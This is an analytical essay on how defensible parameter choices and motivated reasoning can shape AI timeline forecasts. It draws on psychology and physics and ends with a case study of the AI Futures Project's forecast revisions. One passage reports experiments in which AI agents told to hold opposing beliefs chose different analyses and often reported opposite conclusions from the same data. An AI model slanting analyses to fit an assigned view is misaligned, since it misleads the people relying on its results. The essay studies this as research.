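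Kwa's alternative has 8 parameters and took him about 15 hours. Its main quantity is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Human researchers work only on the remaining tasks. If AI can do half of all the tasks, humans have twice as much labour for each remaining one, and if it can do 99%, they have a hundred times as much. The extra labour makes software more efficient, with diminishing returns. Software efficiency multiplied by computing power gives effective compute, and as that grows, the share of tasks AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve. The median date for 99% automation is about 2032.

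Eight parameters still leave a lot of room. On Kwa's S-curve, going from 50% to 99% automation takes 4.6 equal steps, and going from 25% to 99% takes 5.7. He thought that AI could already do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026, and that each step needs between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. His starting growth rates, 5x a year for software and 2.6x for computing power, multiply to 13x a year. If that rate simply held:

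- starting at 50% with the easiest steps takes 2.7 years and gives September 2028
- starting at 25% with the hardest steps takes 9.3 years and gives spring 2035

The real model lets research accelerate and growth in computing power slow down, so its dates differ from these. But changing just two of its inputs, which Kwa described as educated guesses like the rest, can move the date in this simplified calculation by six and a half years. That is much less than the 21 years between 2028 and 2049, though Kwa's figure comes from a model that includes more possible paths for AI progress.

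Kwa concluded that any reasonable timeline model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. One of the AI Futures Model's authors objected that Kwa's simple model seemed to give 99% automation before 2040 an implausibly high probability. Kwa agreed that he was more uncertain overall than his model implied, but said he had no well-considered probabilities to offer. Simple models usually have this drawback, because readers can't inspect the modeler's doubts about what was left out.

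Leaving out a parameter also means choosing a value for it. The AI Futures Model allows AI to compensate slightly for the coding tasks it does badly by doing more of the others. Kwa assumed that it can't. He also left out research taste as a separate skill, which removed about six parameters, and ruled out superexponential growth in capability. Kwa disclosed these choices, but someone who wanted a late date could make the same ones and justify them as simplifications.

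On the other hand, a large model has many obscure parameters that almost nobody will check. For example, the AI Futures Model has a ceiling for coding automation with a default of 105%, which Kwa found somewhat arbitrary. Suppose each of 33 parameters has a defensible adjustment that moves the forecast by one month, and the effects add up. If the forecaster's errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is √33, or about 6 months. If the forecaster makes every adjustment in the preferred direction, the total is 33 months, although no single choice looks suspicious. With 8 parameters, the totals are about 3 months and 8 months. Each parameter usually matters more in a small model, but that also makes readers more likely to argue about it.

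Even a model with few parameters set by judgment can give a date that is sensitive to those choices. In 2023 Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, which forecasts when AI could write scientific papers that people can't distinguish from human work. It starts from measured relationships between computing power and performance, but it also requires estimates of how much more text a human judge needs than a perfect one, and for how many pages the AI must keep fooling the judge. No measurement settles either number. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) gives the method's median as 2033 and describes the date as fairly sensitive to both.

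Evidence can narrow the range of defensible dates more safely than deleting parameters can. Kwa argued that the 2049 date was already hard to defend. If AI could do at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and about 37% a year later, automation was rising too steeply for such a late date, which he estimated should be before about 2045. The 37% came from the AI Futures Model's estimate of uplift, which its authors soon corrected upwards, making the rise steeper still. One of them replied that the evidence on uplift was too thin to rely on, but by August the group had made uplift its preferred method.

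### How much flexibility matters in other fields

Psychologists have measured what happens when researchers make many small choices after seeing their data. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called these choices researcher degrees of freedom. They simulated 15,000 experiments on random numbers, with no real effect to find. A standard test should wrongly report an effect in 5% of such experiments. They then let an imaginary researcher try several analyses and count the experiment as a success if any of them worked:

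| Freedom allowed | False positives |
|---|---|
| Two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Ten more participants per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjusting for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Three groups, with the option of dropping one | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

They also ran a real experiment and truthfully reported that students were almost a year and a half younger after listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles. Their write-up in the style of a published paper mentioned 20 students, two songs and an adjustment for the age of each student's father. The full experiment had 34 students, a third song and about a dozen other questions, and the researchers had checked the results after roughly every ten students. Without the adjustment, the effect was no longer significant.

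Simmons and colleagues thought most researchers who make convenient analysis choices do so because the right choice is ambiguous and they want a particular result, not because they are dishonest. In about 30 articles on reaction times, they found that researchers discarded responses as "too fast" below cut-offs ranging from 100 to 300 milliseconds. None of these cut-offs is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can sincerely defend whichever one helps. A timeline modeller can likewise defend a doubling time of 3.5 months or 5 months. A psychologist can simulate data with no effect and count the false positives, but nobody has an equivalent test for how often a timeline model with no information about AI would return the date its author hoped for.

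But different answers don't show that any analyst wanted a particular one. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data on 2,053 football players, with 146,028 pairings of a player and a referee, and asked whether players with darker skin were more likely to get red cards. The teams' estimates ranged from 11% lower odds for players with dark skin to almost three times the odds, with a median of 31% higher. Twenty of the teams found a statistically significant effect. The teams used 21 different sets of control variables. The analysts' prior beliefs, their expertise and their colleagues' ratings of the analyses did not readily explain the differences.

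So competent people with no obvious motive can get very different results from the same dataset. A wide range of timeline forecasts is therefore poor evidence, by itself, of motivated choice. For the same reason, a single forecaster's date is less certain than it looks, even if the forecaster was honest.

Experiments that use AI agents as the analysts can vary the prior belief alone, but their results conflict. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave agents opposing beliefs about questions in four fields, from political science to biology. The agents chose different kinds of analysis and often reported opposite conclusions from the same data. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes a similar test on immigration and support for social policy. Telling the agents to hold anti-immigration views changed their methods but did not shift their overall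 estimates or final verdicts. Human analysts with strong views had produced biased estimates from the same data.

Human researchers' beliefs seem to have mattered when they studied immigration but not, as far as anyone could tell, when they studied red cards. One possible reason is that people care more about immigration policy. If so, people who forecast AI timelines and have publicly committed to a date are probably more like the immigration researchers. But an AI agent instructed to hold a belief may behave quite differently from a person who has defended one for years.

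### Running every defensible version

If many choices are defensible, a researcher can run all of them and publish every result, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* reports that Silberzahn's team recommends this when recruiting dozens of analysts would cost too much. A specification curve displays the results from lowest to highest and marks under each one the choices that produced it, so a reader can see which choices go with high or low results.

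The uplift formula from August 2026 is small enough to show how this would work for a timeline model. For current uplift, take METR's 1.2x, Greenblatt's 1.7x, Kokotajlo's 2x and Anthropic's 4x. For the doubling time of the excess over 1x, take the 2 months that the staff surveys imply, the adjusted 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo's 5. With an uplift of 20x at the Automated Coder, and counting from mid-August 2026, the twelve combinations give these dates:

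| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling in 2 months | Doubling in 3.5 months | Doubling in 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | September 2027 | July 2028 | May 2029 |
| 1.7x | May 2027 | January 2028 | August 2028 |
| 2x | April 2027 | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4x | January 2027 | May 2027 | September 2027 |

Using the full model's 32x instead of 20x gives another twelve versions, each one and a half to three and a half months later than its 20x counterpart. The 24 dates run from January 2027 to August 2029, with 12 of them before 2028. Kokotajlo's own combination gives a later date than 16 of the others, so a critic who accepts this list can't accuse him of picking the numbers that give the earliest date. A forecaster who wanted 2035 would have to argue for something outside this list.

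A count like "12 out of 24" depends on who wrote the list, so it is not a probability. For example, Lifland and colleagues rejected the 2-month doubling time. Dropping it leaves 16 versions and moves the middle date from December 2027 to April 2028. Some combinations, such as 1.2x now with a 2-month doubling time, also conflict with what Anthropic's heavy users reported in September 2025.

A fuller version would vary the equations as well as the numbers. The choices might include:

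- whether to extrapolate time horizon, uplift or revenue
- whether growth is exponential or superexponential
- whether to use all the data or only the recent, faster period
- whether the Automated Coder needs a low or a high threshold
- whether AI speeds up its own development before then

That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 versions. The forecaster would run a separate simulation for each and publish all 48 medians, each labeled with its choices. An ordinary Monte Carlo simulation can include the same alternatives, but it blends them into one distribution using the forecaster's weights. With separate medians, a reader who rejects superexponential growth can ignore the 24 versions that assume it and look at the rest.

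Lifland and colleagues' website lets readers switch between versions of their model based on time horizon, uplift and revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. He wrote that he had guessed the parameters without doing the calculations in his head, and that the agreement made him slightly more confident. It deserves some weight, but less than agreement between three separate models would, because one person chose all the inputs and the three versions share most of their equations. It would be stronger evidence if people who disagree about timelines each set the parameters for one version and still got similar dates.

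The main limit of a multiverse is that it includes only choices somebody thought to list. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites an experiment by Bertran and colleagues, who let AI agents analyse data freely and then sorted the agents' decisions into a fixed set of categories. About a third of the 1,120 decisions did not fit, and the researchers gave an example of one that changed the conclusion. The April 2025 timeline model also contained a decision that nobody would have listed. Its code made the whole speedup grow exponentially, but the forecasters believed they had programmed only the excess over 1x to grow that way. Correcting the code moved the median by nine months.

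## Which signs separate honest calibration from motivated choice?

Defensible parameter choices can move a forecast by years, so readers can't tell from the predicted date whether the author chose them honestly. Asking the author doesn't settle the question either, because people who reason towards an answer they want generally believe they are being fair.

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished accuracy goals, where someone wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. People with a directional goal still try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, and if they can't, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. But they search their memory for facts and rules that support the answer they want, and don't notice that a different goal would have brought different ones to mind. Kunda called the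 result an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase taken from earlier researchers.

In one of her experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the claim less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and women showed it only when the article described the health risks as serious. The doubters could all have been sincere. A forecaster who says "I chose these numbers on their merits" is reporting how the choice felt, and it could feel the same even if the date had influenced it.

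*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reports that researchers have repeatedly replicated findings of motivated reasoning across many topics and methods. It seems to be especially common when information is ambiguous, as it is for most parameters in a timeline model. Showing that a wish caused a particular judgement is much harder, because people tend to want the things they already believe to be true. The paper describes one experiment that tried to separate belief from desire. Participants said whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. They then rated the methods of an invented study, some without seeing its results. Both belief and desire biased the ratings.

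### What forecasters stand to gain

An early date attracts attention, since officials and journalists have more reason to read about 2027 than about 2060. It also helps raise money, both for AI companies that promise large returns soon and for safety organisations that hope to prevent a disaster soon. It makes sense to prepare hardest for early AI, because people would have so little time, but a forecaster can start to treat the date that deserves the most preparation as the most likely one. And in a group where nearly everyone expects AI soon, a forecaster who gives a late date can look disloyal.

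People can also have motives for choosing late dates. Researchers who remember earlier collapses in AI funding don't want to be associated with hype, and 2050 sounds sober. A late date also leaves career plans intact, is more comfortable for anyone who expects advanced AI to be dangerous, and is safer because nobody can prove it wrong for decades. Lifland described a pressure in this direction when he told AXRP that the *AI 2027* story probably had too few startling events, but that adding more would have given critics "more ammo".

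Other kinds of forecaster face more direct pressure. Martin Wachs, writing about the ethics of public policy forecasting, blamed this pressure for spending on countless projects that politicians wanted but no honest calculation would have justified. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2011) lists "conflating science and advocacy" among the practices that make policy predictions look more certain than they are.

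Almost every AI forecaster has incentives to predict both earlier and later dates, so a critic can find one to explain any forecast. Incentives are mainly useful for guessing which date an author would have welcomed. A reader needs some idea of that date before looking for signs that the author steered towards it.

### Expected answers in physics

Physicists who measure a constant of nature rarely have much reason to prefer one value over another, but knowing what value others have found sometimes seems to have been enough to bias their results.

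Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, tells the story of the speed of light, which physicists now put at about 299,792.5 kilometres per second:

| Published | Measured by | Speed of light (km/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 ± 6 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 ± 15 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 ± 10 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 ± 14 |
| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 ± 9 |
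| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 |

In 1942 the physicist Raymond Birge combined the existing results for the speed of light and recommended 299,776 ± 4 km/s, which was too low by about four times its stated uncertainty. In 1957 he noted that eight results from six investigators, who used four different methods, had agreed about twice as well as their error estimates predicted. He thought this happened because a precise experiment has many faults at first and gives results far from the accepted value. The investigator looks for faults until a result comes out close to that value, and then stops looking.

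Each of those corrections may have been right. The investigators went wrong by stopping when they did, and their agreement hid the mistake. Engineers noticed the problem during the Second World War, when British radar operators guiding bombers found that the recommended value gave systematically wrong distances.

Jeng collects other examples in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*. In 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron that they expected to equal 1. They got 1.02 ± 0.10, but the correct value is about 2. The American physicist Barnett had independently found 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing about Einstein and de Haas's result, he repeated his experiments and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4.

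Bias can also show up as results that agree too well. When laboratories compared the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, with the version that the US standards bureau maintained, the ratio should have been exactly 1. According to Jeng, the published ratios had only a 1 in 200 chance of being so close to 1, given their stated errors. That analysis came from Henrion and Fischhoff's *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2002, first published in 1986), which also describes six measurements of an asymmetry between matter and antimatter that agreed reasonably well until 1973. More accurate measurements since then have differed from the old average by about seven standard deviations, and nobody has found a reason in the experimental procedures.

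The physicists seem to have drifted towards the accepted answer, whether or not they wanted it. For a timeline forecaster, the accepted answer is the date that respected colleagues believe. Several forecasters who agree on 2028 may therefore provide less evidence for that date than they seem to, as with the eight measurements of the speed of light. Physicists eventually corrected their constants with better instruments, but nobody can measure the date of the Automated Coder until it arrives, so anyone looking for bias has to examine how forecasters work.

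### Did the parameters come before the date?

The most direct test is whether a forecaster settled each parameter before or after first seeing the output. This is easy to check if both events have timestamps, as they would in a public code repository. If a value changed after a run, the reader can look for a reason written down at the time and judge whether it would have been just as good before the run.

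Honest forecasters often fail this test. Modelers run a model, notice absurd results and fix them, so some parameters nearly always change after the first output. A motivated forecaster can pass the test by trying out values in a private copy, or by knowing which way each parameter moves the date. Blinding has the same weakness, though it is more a remedy than a test.

A revision log is probably a better sign of honest calibration if the forecaster promised it at the start than if they decided to release it at the end. Kunda reviewed experiments in which people showed less bias when they expected to justify their judgements to others, but only if they were told before they saw the evidence.

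### Do the choices lean one way?

A forecaster's judgement calls can all move the date in the same direction, relative to neutral values, without any bias, because real choices are correlated. Someone who thinks that AI tools are more useful than the studies suggest will set present uplift high, and will probably set the doubling time short for the same reason. Ten independent, unbiased calls would all lean the same way in only 2 of 1,024 cases, or about 0.2% of the time. If three independent opinions decide all ten calls, the calls will all agree a quarter of the time.

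A less extreme imbalance is weak evidence, since eight or more of ten independent choices will lean the same way about 11% of the time by chance. A forecaster can also easily defeat a count by making nine cautious choices that each delay the date by a month and one bold choice that brings it forward by three years. So the reader should work out how many months each choice adds or removes, and examine the largest effects most closely.

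The neutral value needs a source, such as a measurement or the median of other people's estimates. If a range of estimates is available, the reader can also check whether the forecaster's values are near its edge. One value in the fifth of estimates most favourable to a particular date is unremarkable, but the chance of five independent parameters all falling in that fifth is only 1 in 3,125. A multiverse analysis can show whether the combination as a whole is similarly extreme.

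An honest forecaster with better information will also have values near the edge. In 1942, a physicist who reported the correct speed of light would have been far outside Birge's range. Somebody who honestly expects AI much sooner than their colleagues do must disagree with them about something. The test will therefore flag unusual forecasts more readily than dishonest ones. A motivated forecaster can pass it by stretching the range in the direction they favour until their value looks central, so the range is better evidence if someone else supplied it.

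### Does the date stay put while the parameters move?

When a forecaster changes one parameter and then changes another to cancel the effect, they may be choosing parameters to preserve the date. For example, the uplift formula gives May 2028 with 2x uplift now, a doubling time of 5 months and 20x uplift at the Automated Coder. If new evidence raised present uplift to 3x, the date would move to December 2027. Lengthening the doubling time to 6.5 months as well would return it to May 2028.

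This offset would be hard to defend, because the new evidence should have shortened the doubling time. If heavy users at Anthropic really had an uplift of 1.25x in September 2025, then reaching 3x by August 2026 means that uplift grew faster than the forecaster had thought, with the excess over 1x doubling in less than four months.

To run the test, the reader applies the changes one at a time and writes down the date after each. A single offsetting change is weak evidence of motivated choice, but a long record of revisions can reveal it. If ten independent revisions each typically move the date by six months, the final date should typically be about 19 months from the starting date, with only about a 4% chance of being within a month of it.

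But some parameters should move together. The AI Futures Project argued that anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, and a forecaster who does both is being consistent. Climate models show a similar pattern. *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity* found that the overall push human activity gives the climate differed by a factor of two across a wide range of models. Models that responded more strongly to a push tended to use a smaller one. We would expect this if modelling groups, deliberately or not, chose the combination that reproduced the observed warming. The groups at least had a measured temperature to match, which a timeline forecaster does not. A motivated forecaster can avoid detection by making the two changes months apart or by publishing only the final values.

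### When does the search for errors stop?

Each correction Birge's investigator made was legitimate, which makes this kind of bias hard to see. Suppose a timeline model contains 20 mistakes. Ten each make the date two months too early and ten each make it two months too late, so they cancel out. A forecaster who checks the code mainly when the date looks too late might fix eight of the mistakes that make it too late but only two of those that make it too early. The remaining mistakes would make the date a year too early, even though every correction was legitimate.

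Jeng gives a likely example from physics. Nichols and Hull made the first quantitative measurement of the pressure of light, and their result matched Maxwell's theory to within 1%. Later researchers found that the pair had taken some logarithms to the wrong base and made several mistakes with units, and that the corrected results differed from the theory by 10%. Jeng thinks it reasonable to suppose that Nichols and Hull would have checked more carefully if their mistakes had spoiled the agreement. In a review of 21 psychology studies covering roughly 140,000 observations, recording errors also tended to favour the observer's hypothesis. About two-thirds did so, compared with the half expected from unbiased errors.

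People also look harder for flaws in evidence they dislike. Kunda describes an experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it didn't. Both groups were harsher about the methods of the study they disagreed with. Their criticisms, about things like sample size, were reasonable, but they applied them selectively.

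To judge whether a timeline model was calibrated honestly, a reader needs to know which checks the forecaster ran, what prompted each one, and whether the forecaster repeated it after a welcome result. The direction of the corrections is weak evidence by itself, because the reader doesn't know how many of the model's mistakes made the date too late and how many made it too early. If most made it too late, even a fair search would lead to corrections that mostly move the date earlier.

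Checking a surprising result more carefully can be justified. Hutmacher and colleagues set out the argument that if someone has good reasons for a belief, evidence against it is more likely to be flawed. That argument gives little support to a forecaster who holds a date mostly because colleagues do. Even when the extra checking is justified, the welcome result has been checked less and deserves less confidence. A motivated forecaster could also pass the test by running every check on schedule but putting much more effort into some than others. Critics search selectively too, and someone who thinks a date is too early will mostly find mistakes that made it early.

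### Does the model fit the past, and has it changed its author's mind?

A backcast runs a model backwards to see whether it reproduces the known past, and it can catch parameters that make sense only because they produce the desired date. Kokotajlo's 2x speedup and 5-month doubling time, which lead to May 2028, roughly fit the 1.25x speedup that heavy users reported in September 2025. A forecaster who starts from 2x but wants the Automated Coder to arrive at the end of 2030 needs a doubling time of 12.4 months, which implies roughly 1.5x for September 2025. They would have to explain why users understated their speedup. But a forecaster who wants the end of 2027 needs 3.9 months, which implies about 1.15x. That is also close to what users reported, so the backcast doesn't help much in choosing between the end of 2027 and May 2028.

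An honest forecaster can fail a backcast by expecting the future to differ from the past. Lifland's reasons for expecting superexponential growth, for example, hardly depend on past data. A motivated forecaster can also pass one by using a model with enough adjustable numbers. In the 1920s, Robert Millikan and his colleague Cameron believed that cosmic rays came from heavy elements forming between the stars. They fitted their measurements by eye as the sum of three exponential curves and found precise agreement with the theory for oxygen, nitrogen, helium and silicon. The theory was false, and the formulas they used to analyse the data contained errors. Jeng explains that a sum of three exponentials gave them so much freedom that their results were essentially arbitrary.

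Another sign is whether the model has ever changed its author's forecast. Checking this requires the author's forecast from before the first run, preferably in writing, because people can misremember what they used to think. If the author's date has stayed the same through many versions of the model, either the intuition was very good at the start or the model has had no influence. An experienced forecaster may well have a good intuition, particularly if earlier models helped to form it.

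But a change of mind isn't always a good sign. Barnett's experiments seemed to move him from a value near 2 to one not much above 1, which was further from the true value and closer to Einstein's. When a model shifts a forecaster towards the date that most of their colleagues already hold, the forecaster may only be using it as an excuse to agree. A shift away from both the forecaster's earlier view and the group's is better evidence of honest calibration, because it is harder to explain by anything except the model.

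### Two forecasters with the same date

Two hypothetical forecasters, Ines and Marek, both said in spring 2026 that they expected the Automated Coder in summer 2028. That August, both publish the uplift formula with the same values and cite the same surveys. They use an uplift of 1.6x now, a doubling time of 4.5 months, and 25x at the milestone. The excess over 1x has to grow from 0.6 to 24, which takes 5.3 doublings, or 24 months, so both forecast August 2028.

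Any test that uses only the published numbers has to give them the same score. Their values are equally close to the edge of the defensible range, lean the same way and produce the same backcast. But both also kept a log, which shows what they tried before settling on those values:

| Log entry | Uplift now | Doubling time | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, first run | 1.2x | 4.5 months | March 2029 |
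| Ines, second entry | 1.8x | 4.5 months | June 2028 |
| Ines, third entry | 1.6x | 4.5 months | August 2028 |
| Marek, first run | 1.3x | 6 months | October 2029 |
| Marek, second entry | 1.3x | 3.8 months | August 2028 |
| Marek, third entry | 1.6x | 4.5 months | August 2028 |

Before her first run, Ines wrote down a reason for each value and a list of checks to carry out whatever date the model gave. She took her starting uplift from a small trial. One check compared it with a larger survey, which raised it to 1.8x and moved the date to June 2028, in the summer she had predicted. She could have stopped there, but she went on to the last check, found duplicate answers in the survey and lowered the uplift to 1.6x.

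Marek's first run gave October 2029. Forty minutes later he shortened the doubling time to 3.8 months, citing a survey he had had since May, and the date became August 2028. He then made no changes for two weeks. When the larger survey came out, he raised present uplift to 1.6x, which by itself would have moved the date to April 2028. In the same entry he lengthened the doubling time to 4.5 months "to be conservative", which brought the date back to August 2028.

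Marek's log can justify strong suspicion that he steered the model, but it can't prove it, because nobody knows how often honest forecasters and those who steer leave logs like his. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that he steered. If forecasters who steer leave such a log 30% of the time and honest ones 5% of the time, the reader should move to 86%. If honest forecasters leave one 15% of the time, because people often remember a relevant survey only when a result surprises them, the reader should move only to 67%.

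Ines isn't fully cleared either, since she could have tried dozens of values in a private spreadsheet before making her first entry. Her log makes that less likely, because someone who had already tested values would have had little reason to start with March 2029 unless she wanted to look honest.

Even if Marek did steer his model, a reader can't tell from the log whether he hoped for 2028 or was convinced of it. The distinction matters little to someone trying to learn when the Automated Coder will arrive, because either way Marek would probably have kept adjusting the model until it returned 2028.

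## What does the record of the AI Futures Project show?

The AI Futures Project publishes a record fairly close to the logs that Ines and Marek kept, which few forecasters do. In January 2026 it listed the medians that Kokotajlo and Lifland had given for artificial general intelligence (AGI) over the years, often with a link to a public statement and sometimes with a reason. Since April 2026 it has explained its main parameter changes in regular updates.

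The AI Futures Project now defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Some older forecasts were for slightly different milestones. The project inferred Kokotajlo's first two medians from the probabilities he gave for 2040.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Reason given | Credited to a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | none | no |
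| Early 2020 | about 2050 | none | no |
| November 2020 | 2030 | none | no |
| August 2021 | 2029 | none | no |
| December 2022 | 2027 | none, but he had joined OpenAI that year | no |
| February 2025 | 2028 | the benchmarks-and-gaps argument | yes |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | a conversation with Greenblatt | no |
| November 2025 | about 2030 | events were slower than in *AI 2027* | no |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | none | not in the list |

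| Date of forecast | Lifland's median | Reason given | Credited to a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | close to Karnofsky's view; he thought AI people leaned towards early dates | no |
| July 2022 | 2050 | AI beat his forecasts on two benchmarks | no |
| January 2024 | 2038 | not sure; probably GPT-4 and Cotra's revised forecast | no |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | not sure; partly time spent with people who expected AI sooner | no |
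| December 2024 | 2032 | early versions of the timeline model gave earlier dates than he expected; high RE-Bench scores | partly |
| April 2025 | 2031 | both versions of the finished model gave early dates | yes |
| July 2025 | 2033 | corrections to the model; evidence that AI was slowing programmers down | partly |
| November 2025 | 2035 | early results from the replacement model | yes |

Most of the change in forecasts came before the project had a model. Kokotajlo's median fell by 43 years and Lifland's by 25, and neither credited a model for the change. Comparing shifts in years slightly understates the models' influence, because a median only a few years away has little room to fall. Kokotajlo's move from 2027 to 2028 was only one year, but it lengthened his expected wait by about 40%.

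The list may also omit some of what influenced the forecasts. It gives no reason for Kokotajlo's move from 2050 to 2030, but he made that move in the year Cotra's biological anchors report came out, and he later recalled getting about 2030 when he put his own parameters into her spreadsheet. In January 2026 he was mostly following the new model, as he had written a month earlier. The list's dates are more reliable than its reasons, because the project compiled it years after many of the forecasts and Lifland admits he has forgotten the reasons for two of his changes.

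Kokotajlo's one clear example of a model changing his mind is weaker than it looks, because by his own account events such as the pretraining slowdown (smaller gains than expected from training ever larger models) had probably prepared him to accept the benchmarks-and-gaps argument. If so, the slowdown changed his forecast and he used the model to explain the change. A reader who has already accounted for the slowdown would then be counting it twice by also updating on Kokotajlo's change.

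Lifland is a better example. Models at least partly explain four of his seven moves, two towards earlier dates and two towards later ones. The first two brought him closer to Kokotajlo, so a colleague's influence could explain them just as well. The move to 2035 took him further away, because Kokotajlo was then at about 2030. But it also returned his median to where it had started in mid-2024, after a year and a half of modelling. In between, it had been as early as 2031.

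Kokotajlo's medians are strong evidence against one version of the tuning charge, that he was protecting 2027. He held that date for two years, then moved away from it three times in the year that *AI 2027* made it famous. Even at publication, Alexander answered "Sort of no" to the question of whether the team really expected events to move so fast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he explained that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and that readers might think of the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

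But Kokotajlo's revisions in 2025 also followed opinion in the field. Greenblatt had written in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that the year had not brought the unusually fast progress he had thought plausible, and Kokotajlo moved his date to the end of 2029 after talking to him. The later date was a reasonable response to evidence, but Kokotajlo revised it first, based on events and conversation, and fitted a model afterwards.

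### April 2026: a lower bar for the Automated Coder

By the spring, the AI Futures Project had reversed direction, moving Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. It switched to a new version of METR's time-horizon measurements and added three new AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Both forecasters also lowered their estimates of the time horizon's current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo then cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

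All of these changes point towards an earlier date, but that could easily be because AI had just improved faster than they expected. The change in the required horizon is the most suspicious, because no measurement supports it. Kokotajlo had expected to wait almost four years. By a rough calculation, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 shortens that wait by about a year. Cutting the required horizon to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or just over six months at 4 months each, and less if growth is superexponential. So the doubling time probably accounted for about two-thirds of the reduction. Lifland reported no cut in the required horizon, and his median moved at least as far.

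Kokotajlo also risked counting Opus 4.6 three times. Its score was one of the new data points, it helped justify the shorter doubling time, and it was his reason for lowering the requirement. The third use is legitimate only if the system was more capable than its measured horizon implied, which was quite possible given how imprecise the measurement was. Cotra, who had joined METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that Opus 4.6 could complete about half of tasks that take a human 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had nearly run out of tasks hard enough to test it.

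If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, dividing the required horizon by three has the same effect as multiplying the current one by three. Kokotajlo was in effect treating a 12-hour system as a 36-hour one, which is well inside METR's interval. So the change was defensible, and Cotra's surprise makes it less likely that Kokotajlo was impressed only because he wanted to be. But someone who found the system disappointing could have used the same interval to argue for 6 hours and a later date.

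### August 2026: do three methods count as three?

In August the project stopped relying on time horizons alone. Each author combined three methods, based on time horizon, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue, using weights they chose themselves. The authors liked the uplift method best. Lifland and colleagues were surprised that the methods gave such similar dates and found this somewhat encouraging. Kokotajlo went further and wrote that the methods had "independently" given basically the same answer.

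Each of the three methods estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. The rest of the AI Futures Model then calculates when anyone will have that much, using the same assumptions about computing power, human researchers and AI's contribution to research. The three dates are therefore not fully independent. If the shared assumptions make progress too fast, all three dates will be too early.

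Kokotajlo also chose the thresholds for reaching the milestone. Nobody knows what time horizon or how much revenue an AI company will have at that point, and the current growth rates of uplift and revenue are partly judgements too. In April, he had lowered the required time horizon in a model whose results he already knew. Unless he changed it again before August, that decision partly explains why one of his three dates agreed with the others.

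This overlap makes averaging the methods less useful. If three methods have errors of equal size, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of 3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ) independent methods. That number is 3 with no correlation, 1.5 with a correlation of 0.5, and about 1.15 with a correlation of 0.8. Nobody has measured the correlation here, but it can hardly be low when the methods share so many equations and inputs.

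Close agreement between methods is a reason to doubt that they are independent. Kokotajlo put a 10% chance on the Automated Coder arriving before January 2027 and another 10% on it arriving after April 2030. If each of his three methods were that uncertain and their errors were unrelated, their medians would typically have spread over about two years, and would fall within six months of each other only about 4% of the time. Birge was suspicious of the speed-of-light measurements for the same reason. The agreement here has an innocent explanation, because the methods share most of their equations and so should agree.

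In a footnote to the update, the authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased and say they tried to make their estimates blind, without looking at the results. This would have prevented them from adjusting a number until the model gave a date they thought was right, but they could still have been influenced by what they already knew. Kokotajlo had published a median of mid-2028 four months earlier, and he didn't need to run the model to know that a lower uplift would give a later date.

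Lifland, the one exception, had seen the simple uplift model's results, but this probably did little harm. His median was January 2030, against January 2029 for Halstead and November 2027 for Kokotajlo, so if he did choose parameters to reach a particular date, it wasn't the one his co-authors preferred. Halstead's date is perhaps the most informative of the three, because it came from his first set of parameters. It was more than a year later than Kokotajlo's, although both used the same equations.

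The AI Futures Project had changed its main method, yet Kokotajlo's median moved only about seven months and Lifland's about six. A date that barely moves when the model changes can be a sign of motivated choice, but it could also mean that the old and new methods were both roughly right. Kokotajlo's two medians aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Kokotajlo's uplift parameters are evidence against a deliberate search for early dates. Five weeks before the update, Kwa had estimated from Anthropic's code output that coding agents alone had more than doubled its researchers' total output, under every economic model he tried. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so the speedup for coding should have been larger. Kokotajlo nevertheless chose 2x for coding and then lengthened the doubling time to 5 months.

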